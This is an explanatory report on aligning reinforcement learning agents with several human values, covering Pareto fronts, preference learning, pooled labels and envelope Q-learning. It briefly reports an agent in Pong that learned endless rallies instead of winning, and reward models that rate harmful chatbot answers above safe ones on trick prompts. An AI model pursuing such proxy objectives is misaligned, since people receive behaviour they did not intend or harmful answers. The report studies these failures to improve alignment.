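# Aligning agents with several human values at once: learning from preferences, sets of policies and the choice of trade-offs

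## Background: rewards with several parts and learning from comparisons

An artificial agent that acts on people's behalf usually has to serve several *values* at once, meaning things people care about, such as speed or safety. People want a delivery robot to be quick but also careful around pedestrians and parcels, and often it can be quicker only by being less careful, or more careful only by being slower. Preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents for such situations when nobody has defined good behaviour numerically. It combines two older lines of research. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate numerical reward for each value, and a value with such a reward is called an *objective*. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers rewards from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour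 is better.

### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A rule that sets the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action, is called a *policy*.

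An *episode* is one run of the task, such as a single delivery. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours reaching it sooner. Because most tasks involve chance, training aims to maximise the average, or expected, return. With a single reward, all policies can be ranked by expected return, with ties possible.

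### Rewards with several parts

Many tasks have several objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want to generate power, supply water for irrigation and prevent floods. Engineers commonly combine such objectives into a single reward, with a large penalty for a flood and a bonus for power, then watch what the agent does and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable.

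The alternative is a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. The return is then also a list. Keeping the objectives separate preserves information that is lost when they are combined into one number. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a household robot breaks a vase and its owner wants to know why it did not swerve. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451, which does not explain its choice. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then question the estimate or object that bumping into the dog would have done little harm.

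The price is that lists of numbers do not fall into a single order. Take a delivery robot with four possible policies, each with an expected return for speed and one for care, where higher is better:

| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

The robot must run one of the four policies throughout and may not choose among them at random. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is both faster and more careful, so someone who values only speed and care has no reason to pick D. No other policy in the example dominates another. Moving from B to A gains six points of speed and loses four of care, and moving from B to C does the reverse. Even A, which scores 10 for speed, does not dominate D, because D is more careful. The *Pareto front* consists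 of the returns of all policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. Dominance rules out D but cannot rank the other three.

Ranking them takes a *scalarisation*, a function that turns a vector return into one number. (Hayes and colleagues, like much of the literature, also use the name "utility function".) The simplest is the weighted sum. With a vector r and a list of weights w, it is

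w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

where d is the number of objectives and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Such a list of weights is a *weighting*. If speed has weight 0.8 and care 0.2, policy A scores 8, B scores 4, D scores 3 and C scores 2. Swap the two weights and C comes first with 8 while A drops to last with 2. The weighting thus decides which of the undominated policies wins, and nothing in the table says which weighting to use. If the scalarisation is sure to be a weighted sum, an agent's designers need not keep the whole front: a convex coverage set, which holds a best policy for every weighting, will do and is often much smaller.

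The weighted sum also has a practical advantage. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that applying it to the reward at each step leads to the same solutions as applying it to the return at the end. Once the weights are fixed, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore be used. Other scalarisations generally lack this property. Suppose the rule takes the lower of two scores, and a two-step task gives rewards of (4, 0) and then (0, 4) with no discount. The return is (4, 4), so applying the rule at the end gives 4. Applying it at each step gives 0 both times, for a total of 0. Rules like this, which protect the worst-served objective, therefore need algorithms that work with the vector return.

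### Learning a reward from comparisons

All of this assumes that someone can write the rewards down. It is not clear how to do that for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a crude stand-in often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people's comparisons of short video clips. Others had already trained agents from human ratings and rankings, mostly on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks represent the policy and the reward. Lambert treats their paper as the primary reference for the work that followed.

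Their method runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a program picks out pairs of *segments*, short stretches of behaviour. In the 2017 experiments these lasted one to two seconds.
2. A *teacher* watches both segments and gives a label: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. If the teacher cannot compare them, the program discards the pair.
3. A reward model, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, adjusts its parameters to predict the labels collected so far.
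4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn a high return from the learned reward. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and so new pairs to compare.

The third step needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and labels, which are choices. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, supplies it. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the learned reward over the two segments. The model assumes that

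P(teacher prefers segment 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Suppose the reward model gives one clip of the delivery robot a total of 3 and another a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 would raise the chance to about 0.95, and a difference of zero would make it 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

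The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero. This does little harm when there is one reward, but it becomes awkward when a rule has to compare the levels of two learned rewards, as the "lower of the two" rule does.

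Fitting the model means minimising the *cross-entropy loss*. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the teacher's label. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the teacher picks the first clip and 1.31 if the teacher picks the second, so labels to which the model gave a low probability have the largest effect on its parameters. If teachers see the same pair many times and choose the first clip in 73% of cases, the best-fitting difference is 1.

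This formula doesn't account for people pressing the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. The formula also gives every moment in a clip equal weight when it adds up rewards, whereas people react strongly to striking moments. *Preference Transformer* (2023) instead uses a weighted sum, in which the model learns how much each moment matters. In a maze task, the learned weights peaked where the simulated robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

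The 2017 results made the approach look practical. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the agent close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a reward function for. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Collecting comparisons throughout training also mattered. When they all came from the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. The same method later became the standard way to align large language models with human preferences, as Liu and colleagues describe, though it is now one part of a longer training process.

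### Scripted teachers

In most experiments in this field, the teacher is a program. A *scripted teacher* adds up a true reward, which is hidden from the agent, over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, give two reasons for using one. A program answers immediately, so researchers can test many algorithms under the same conditions. They also know the true reward, so they can measure how much of it the trained agent earns and compare that with an agent trained on the true reward directly, which Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, call the *oracle*. Researchers can't make this measurement with a human teacher because they don't have access to the person's reward function.

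A flawless scripted teacher makes the problem too easy, so Lee and colleagues built faulty ones. One chooses its answers at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Another gives more weight to the end of a segment, a third skips pairs in which neither segment is good, a fourth labels nearly tied segments as equal, and a fifth gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The two leading algorithms at the time performed fairly well with skipping and ties but often did badly when labels could be wrong.

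Even the faulty programs start from a known reward and then depart from it, whereas a person may be judging by something else. *Preference Transformer* compared human and scripted labels on the same pairs and found that they often disagreed on every task. In the maze, for example, people considered the direction the robot was heading, which was not part of the script. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most human labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen showed them the true returns as a tiebreaker.

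How much this harms the final policy varies by task. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, and were better on one walking task because people had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching from scripted to human teachers left the score about the same on a hopping dataset (105.7 against 109.3) but cut it from 108.1 to 90.8 on a walking one. Good results with scripted teachers are evidence that a method can recover a reward when one exists and the answers are based on it, but they are weaker evidence of how the method will perform with people.

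### One person with several values, several people with different priorities

The word "objective" has two meanings that the literature often conflates. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. An objective can stand for a value, such as freedom, economic benefit or environmental impact, and a single person may hold all of these values. It can also stand for a person, in which case its score measures how well the agent serves that person.

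The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the weights mean different things. If the columns are speed and care as one customer sees them, the weights describe that customer's priorities. Policy A is then a fast and careless delivery, and the customer who chooses it bears the consequences. If the columns are the satisfaction of two neighbours, the weights set how much each neighbour counts. Policy A then gives the first neighbour everything and the second nothing, and whoever chooses it has decided between them.

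The two cases also combine. Two neighbours may both value speed and care but weigh them differently, say 0.8 and 0.2 for the first and 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. Policies A, B, C and D are then worth 8, 4, 2 and 3 to the first neighbour and 3, 4, 7 and 3 to the second. A could not be ranked against D when the reward had one part for each value, but it dominates D when the reward has one part for each person, because the first neighbour does better under A and the second does no worse. Adikari and colleagues set up their problem in this form. In their illustration, the environment has three reward components (forward velocity, jump height and energy cost), two teachers weigh them differently, and the agent learns a reward with two parts, one for each teacher.

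Confusing the cases already distorts the learned reward. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most methods that learn from human feedback assume a single underlying reward and treat disagreement among annotators as noise. Suppose half the teachers always prefer the fast clip and the other half always prefer the careful one. The pooled labels split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model fits them best with a reward difference of zero. The learned reward then rates the two clips as equally good, although none of the teachers do. A single undecided teacher who tossed a coin each time would have produced the same split.

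## Why choosing one weighting is a value judgement

Teachers who prefer fast clips and teachers who prefer careful ones disagree about a trade-off, and a reward model that averages their labels does not resolve that disagreement. Somebody still has to decide how much speed should count against care. That is a *value judgement*, a claim about what matters more rather than about what will happen. Facts about the environment determine the Pareto front, but Pareto dominance cannot rank the policies on it against each other, so choosing one requires a value judgement.

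### Testing the argument

Once people have chosen which objectives to count and which policies to allow, the front is a factual matter, and two engineers with opposite priorities should compute the same one. Changing either choice can change the front. If noise were a third objective and D were the quietest of the robot's four policies, B would no longer dominate D, and D would join the front. If the operator instead let the robot toss a coin before each delivery and run A on heads and C on tails, the robot would average 5 for speed and 5 for care. That beats B on both, so B would no longer be on the front.

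Dominance, which leaves A, B and C unranked, itself rests on the small assumption that more of an objective is never worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, leave this assumption out of their definition of a multi-objective goal, although they presume that any reasonable goal would satisfy it.

Facts alone cannot settle which policy to choose. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of customers would choose A. This supports A only if the decision should follow customers' wishes rather than those of the pedestrians whom the robot nearly hits. Engineers could avoid stating a priority by picking the policy in the middle of the front or by drawing lots, but the robot would still run one policy rather than another, and a pedestrian could still ask why that way of choosing was good enough.

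The added claim need not be very precise. A comes first under every weighting that gives speed more than 0.5, so someone who chooses A need only hold that a point of speed matters more than a point of care. The claim need not be a weighting at all. Someone who wants neither objective to fall very low has a good reason to choose B, even though no weighting puts it first. B scores 4 whatever the weights are, but A scores higher whenever speed has a weight above 0.4, C scores higher whenever care does, and at least one of these conditions always holds.

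Calling the choice a value judgement does not make it arbitrary. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, distinguishes pluralism, the view that there are many moral values, from relativism on the ground that pluralists hold that there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

### Equal weights are not neutral

Choosing equal weights is still a value judgement, because the result depends on the scale used for each objective. With a weight of 0.5 for each objective, A and C tie at 5, B scores 4 and D scores 3. If an engineer records care on a scale twice as large, C's care score becomes 20 and B's becomes 8. With the same equal weights, A then scores 5, B scores 6 and C scores 10. C now wins outright, although nothing about the robot, the parcels or the pedestrians has changed.

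Doubling an objective's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight. If care's scale doubled, the engineer would have to lower its share of the weight from one half to one third to restore the original ranking. A weight therefore means nothing without stated units. The ranking depends on the exchange rate that weights and units together imply, such as how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one dropped parcel. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call this the calibration problem in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, and consider setting some relative scale between objectives unavoidable.

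A common remedy is to rescale every objective so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the dependence on units, but the ranking now depends on which policies happen to be on the list. Add a useless policy F that scores 0 for speed and −10 for care, perhaps because the robot stands in the road and drops things. Everyone would reject F. Its presence nevertheless stretches the care scale, and with equal weights the results change:

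| Policy | Rescaled, without F | Rescaled, with F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.475 |

A and C were tied, and now A wins by a wide margin because there is a worse way of being careless than A's.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also removes the dependence on units, as Vamplew and colleagues mention in their 2024 overview. B then comes first with 16, and it stays first if every care score is doubled. But the product depends on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to every care score puts A first with 100, against 56 for B. The same shift would not change the ranking under a weighted sum.

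### Comparisons do not supply a common unit

Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards learned from comparisons have a kind of common unit, because a reward difference of 1 means that the teacher prefers the better segment about 73% of the time, whichever value the teacher is judging. This unit doesn't settle how to weight the values, since it measures how reliably a teacher tells segments apart rather than how much the difference matters.

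Suppose one teacher judges only speed and another judges only care. A one-minute difference in delivery time is hard to see, so the speed teacher picks the faster robot only 73% of the time, and the learned difference in reward is 1. A dropped parcel is obvious, so the care teacher picks the robot that doesn't drop its parcel 95% of the time, and the learned difference is about 3. With equal weights, the agent treats one dropped parcel as equivalent to a three-minute delay, although neither teacher compared parcels with minutes. If the speed teacher used a stopwatch and became 95% reliable too, one dropped parcel would be equivalent to a one-minute delay.

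*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form of the choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option with expected utility U is proportional to e^(βU). The parameter β measures how consistently the person chooses. Because only the product βU appears in the formula, tripling β and dividing every utility by three leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether a teacher cares a great deal and answers carelessly or cares less and answers carefully.

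If a teacher never makes a mistake, the reward model can always fit the labels better by making the difference between rewards larger, so no finite difference is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty for large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution. The strength of this penalty, which an engineer picks, then helps determine the scale of the rewards.

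Engineers can get an exchange rate between speed and care by showing a teacher whole deliveries, some faster and some more careful, and asking which is better overall. The answers carry information about how many minutes a parcel is worth because the teacher makes that value judgement when choosing, and the model then copies it.

### What happens when labels are pooled

If many teachers answer such questions, we can pool their labels and train one reward model on them. The model learns a compromise between the teachers, which may not be the right one. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this compromise is. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, such as the teacher's identity or the value the teacher was asked to judge.

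They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is also a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any option any reward. The two rankings agree because, apart from the effect of the penalty, the best-fitting model matches each option's average win rate in the data, and under the Bradley-Terry formula an option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate.

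An option can win most comparisons and still provide less total benefit. Suppose 60 people gain 1 from option x and nothing from y, while 40 people gain 10 from y and nothing from x. If they all answer honestly, x wins 60% of the comparisons and the model gives it the higher reward. But the total benefit is 60 from x and 400 from y, on the disputed assumption that one person's gain is comparable with another's. No algorithm could correct this from the labels alone, because the labels would be identical if the 40 people gained only 1 each from y, and x would then have the larger total. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm given only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

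Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little but harms poorer students a lot.

The outcome is not always this bad, because the learned ranking usually matches average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Average benefit is also not obviously the right target, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to a minority with extreme preferences. But choosing between counting wins and adding up benefits is another judgement about what matters, and a team that pools its labels makes that judgement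 without discussing it.

The Borda count also depends on which other options people see. Suppose 60 people prefer x to y and y to z, while 40 prefer y to z and z to x. If people compare only x and y, x wins. If z is added, x wins 60% of its comparisons on average and y wins 70%, because everyone prefers y to z. The learned reward now ranks y first, although 60% of people still prefer x to y. Those 60 people could put x first again by falsely claiming to prefer z to y. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this kind of incentive to misreport as a weakness of reward learning in practice.

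Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the case in which different labels reflect different values. They used a public dataset of chatbot conversations in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, the helpfulness model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model recognised the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and the combined model 68.2%. The combined model's trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness resulted from the mixture of labels and the fitting procedure, without anyone having to decide that it was acceptable.

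As an alternative, they trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then ranked answers by the bottom of that range. In one version, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This is a useful safeguard when nobody recorded which value each rater was judging. But ranking by the bottom of the range is still a decision to give extra weight to whichever value an answer serves worst.

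### Can values be measured against each other?

The data do not show the exchange rate between values, and some philosophers doubt that one always exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes two kinds of pluralist. Foundational pluralists think there are several basic values and no single value that subsumes them. Non-foundational pluralists think the many values people weigh when choosing all contribute to one more fundamental value. On the second view, speed and care might both matter only because they contribute to people's wellbeing. Finding the right weighting would then mean estimating how much wellbeing a minute or a parcel is worth. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that weightings are value judgements, but it succeeds only if everyone first agrees that wellbeing is the one thing that matters and agrees on what it is. Foundational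 pluralists avoid that commitment, but they have to explain how basic values can be compared at all.

Values that resist comparison are *incommensurable*, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Philosophers use the term in a weaker and a stronger sense. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, Ruth Chang and others apply it where people can rank two things but cannot say by how much one is better. For example, oatmeal may be a clearly better breakfast than cereal even though no number expresses the gap. Joseph Raz and others reserve the term for cases where even a ranking is impossible. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2021) gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and a philosopher, where neither option may seem at least as good as the other.

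If speed and care are incommensurable only in the weaker sense, a customer can still rank the robot's four policies and pick one, but there may be no true weighting behind the ranking. In the stronger sense, the customer may be unable to rank A against C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, and stress that it differs from finding two options equally good. If A and C were equally good, a slightly faster version of A would be better than C. A customer who still cannot say which is better therefore does not regard A and C as equal. No weighting describes this customer, because in a weighted sum that gives speed some weight, any improvement in speed breaks a tie.

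Chang has argued that some of these hard cases involve a fourth relation, *parity*, in which two options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the argument relies on a principle about small differences in a single respect, and that this principle may already assume what Chang wants to prove. The robot's designers can leave that debate open. A robot has to do something, but running A does not show that A was the better option.

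In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the classic textbook of decision analysis, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa treat trade-offs as something people can work out by answering structured questions. An analyst might ask a customer what speed score would make a policy that scores only 2 for care exactly as good as B, which scores 4 for both. A customer who answers "7" would give up two points of care for three of speed, which implies a weight of 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for care. Under those weights C wins with 6, and A and B tie at 4. The analyst then repeats the question from other starting points. If the rate stays the same, a weighted sum describes the customer's preferences well. If the customer wants more and more speed for each further point of care given up, the analyst needs a curved scalarisation instead. If the answers contradict each other, the customer can reconsider them.

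This procedure solves the problem of units. The customer thinks about actual deliveries, so if someone doubles the care scale, the same answer yields a smaller weight per point. But the procedure requires the customer to have a break-even point, and someone who would refuse any extra risk to a pedestrian, however large the gain in speed, does not have one.

It is less clear whether the questions uncover a trade-off or create one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the view that they create it. They propose modelling human decisions in three stages: people *evaluate* the options by several separate standards, *commensurate* the results (put them on a common scale) where they can, and then *decide*. On this account, people form the exchange rate between values by deliberating, so it may differ from one context to another and sometimes doesn't exist. Decision analysts can accept most of this, because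 their method shows only that a person can arrive at consistent trade-offs, and it leaves the person responsible for them.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers also disagree about whether agents need vector rewards at all. The dispute goes back to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number (a scalar reward) received over time. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They remarked in passing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

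Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations are too limited. Policies such as B can lie on the Pareto front without being best for any weighting. A single number also can't capture a strict priority ordering, in which no amount of speed makes up for any loss of care.

Skalse and Abate later showed that a single reward, given at each step based on the current state and action, can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, rules that maximise whichever objective is worst served, and rules that maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold.

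The robot's policies show why no weights can reproduce the ranking by worst-served objective, which puts B above A, C and D. Let a be the weight on speed and b the weight on care, where either can be negative. For B to beat A, 4b must exceed 6a. For B to beat C, 4a must exceed 6b. Adding these conditions gives 4(a + b) > 6(a + b), which is possible only if a + b is negative. But for B to beat D, a + b must be positive, so no weights satisfy all three conditions.

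However, if engineers already know that they want B, and B is a fixed rule that picks one action in each state, they can always write a single reward that makes B optimal. Skalse and Abate do not rely on this easier test because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that, apart from the problem of multiple objectives, no reward of this step-by-step kind can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for identifying them.

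In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a single reward can represent a goal if and only if the preferences behind it meet five conditions. These include completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, and continuity, which requires break-even points. They also include independence, which means that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same third prospect.

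Hard limits can violate independence. Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible, provided its average care score is at least 2. This rule favours B over A, because A scores 0 for care. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot runs C instead. Half A and half C averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, while half B and half C averages 2 and 7. Both mixtures meet the limit and the one with A is faster, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such rules do not always fit their definition of a goal. Skalse and Abate regard many of the same rules as useful tasks that ordinary rewards cannot express. The two groups agree on the mathematics and differ mainly over whether a rational goal must obey independence and continuity.

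None of these theorems determines which weights to use when a weighted sum is appropriate. Skalse and Abate note that their result parallels the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount that, to conclude that the weights should be equal, Harsanyi needed a separate argument about a decision-maker who might turn out to be any member of the group.

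Even if Silver and colleagues are right that one number can express a settled trade-off, whoever writes the reward still chooses the weights, and does so before training begins. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues, arguing that combining several objectives with a fixed formula is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. In the reader's view, the real advantages of keeping the objectives separate are that people can inspect the individual scores and can change the formula while the agent is running.

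The reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues is more persuasive on this second question. They observe that the engineers who build a self-driving car are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for how others use it. Priorities also change, and unplanned situations arise, such as a parrot flying into an automated factory that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They recommend that the agent learn policies for many possible trade-offs, that a responsible person or system select one, and that overseers review the results and adjust the selection. LEMUR likewise never learns the weights between teachers from feedback, and stakeholders choose from the finished set. These arrangements don't make the value judgement any easier, but they let someone make it later, after seeing the available trade-offs, and revise it without training the agent from scratch.

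### Are preferences the right basis?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption, which this report has made so far, that an agent should follow people's preferences once it knows them and can combine them. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. It leaves out the person's reasons, for example that an action was honest or a delivery was dangerous, and without them an agent cannot reliably tell how the person would judge a new case. Preferences also shift over time and adapt to circumstances. Residents who have grown used to reckless robots may stop objecting to them, and a weighting inferred from their choices would then give care too little weight, even if it described those choices accurately.

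Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preference data often do not contain preferences in the usual sense. Raters who compare chatbot answers are generally judging how well each answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not saying what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should be aligned with standards appropriate to their roles, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. Comparisons would remain useful as evidence about what those standards require, but a majority would not automatically prevail. For instance, copyright holders might have a veto over stories that copied protected work, even if most users enjoyed them.

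The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants that influence many parts of a person's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single rewards in narrow settings where people readily weigh one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and ordinary parcel delivery seems to be one of these settings. Their proposal also changes the question people answer more than it removes the need for trade-offs. Residents, customers and the operator would discuss what a good delivery robot does instead of reporting which clip they like. Even if they all agreed that it should be prompt and careful, they would still have to decide how late a parcel may arrive for the sake of a safer route.

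## How a set of policies is computed and scored

People can more easily decide how late a parcel may arrive when they can see how much extra care each delay would allow. To show them, an engineer needs a set of policies with different trade-offs. If the vector reward is already available, the engineer can train a separate policy for each weighting, one network that takes the weighting as an input, or a network that generates a new policy for each weighting.

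### One training run per weighting

The simplest method is to pick a weighting, combine the objectives into one reward, train a policy with an ordinary algorithm, and repeat with another weighting. If the engineer moves the weight on speed from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs. Weights below 0.5 lead to policy C, weights above 0.5 lead to policy A, and the two tie at 0.5, so the 11 runs produce only two different policies.

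Hayes and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated reservoir, where the objectives were to avoid floods and meet the demand for water. They trained 30 policies on 30 random weightings, and most made nearly the same trade-off. A single run of an evolutionary method, which favoured policies that were undominated and far apart, gave a wider spread of trade-offs.

Engineers can save runs by using earlier results to choose the next weighting. For the robot, a method called optimistic linear support would start with the two extreme weightings, which give policies C and A. Both policies score 5 when speed has a weight of 0.5, and a new policy could improve on them most at that weighting. A third run there finds nothing better than 5, so the search can stop. The best achievable score, plotted against the weight, never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so no policy can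 outscore the better of C and A at the weightings in between.

The number of weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. Steps of 0.1 give 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Vamplew and colleagues note that most research uses two to four objectives, whereas an agent based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten. Ten objectives would give 92,378 weightings. Training that many large language models is infeasible, so some researchers instead average the parameters of a few trained models.

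### One network for every weighting

A *weight-conditioned* policy is a single network that takes both the state and the weighting as input. Users can change the trade-off by changing the weighting, without retraining. Similar weightings often require similar behaviour, which the network has to learn only once.

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, an influential method of this kind developed from ordinary Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent estimates a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the return it can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target, the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

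With a vector reward, each Q-value is a list with one number per objective, and it depends on the weighting w. An older method, the scalarised update, looks at the next state and picks the action whose list scores highest under w, but considers only the lists that the network has learned for w itself. The envelope update also considers the lists learned for other weightings. Its target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*)

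where r is the vector reward, s′ is the next state, and a\* and w\* are the action and weighting whose list has the highest score w·Q(s′, a\*, w\*). The agent may borrow a list from another weighting, but it always scores that list with its own.

Suppose the weighting is 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for care, γ is 0.9, and the last step earned (1, 0). For this weighting, the best return the network predicts from the next state is (3, 3), which scores 3. While practising with a different weighting, the robot found a fast route from the same state worth (10, 0), which scores 8 under the current weighting. The scalarised update does not use this route, so its target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (3, 3) = (3.7, 2.7). The envelope update does, so its target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (10, 0).

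The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a random weighting for the episode. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted Q-value and sometimes a random one, and the program stores each step.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and a separate batch of random weightings, and pairs every step with every weighting. It can do this because a step earns the same vector reward whatever the weighting.
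3. It computes the target for each pair. Searching all possible weightings for w\* would take too long, so it searches only those in the batch.
4. It adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the targets. Early in training, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted list and the target list. The emphasis then shifts gradually to the difference between their weighted scores.

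Yang and colleagues proved that each exact update shrinks the largest error in weighted score to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 22 updates reduce it to less than a tenth of its original size. The proof covers exact updates for all states, actions and weightings at once, so it does not guarantee that a neural network trained on samples will succeed.

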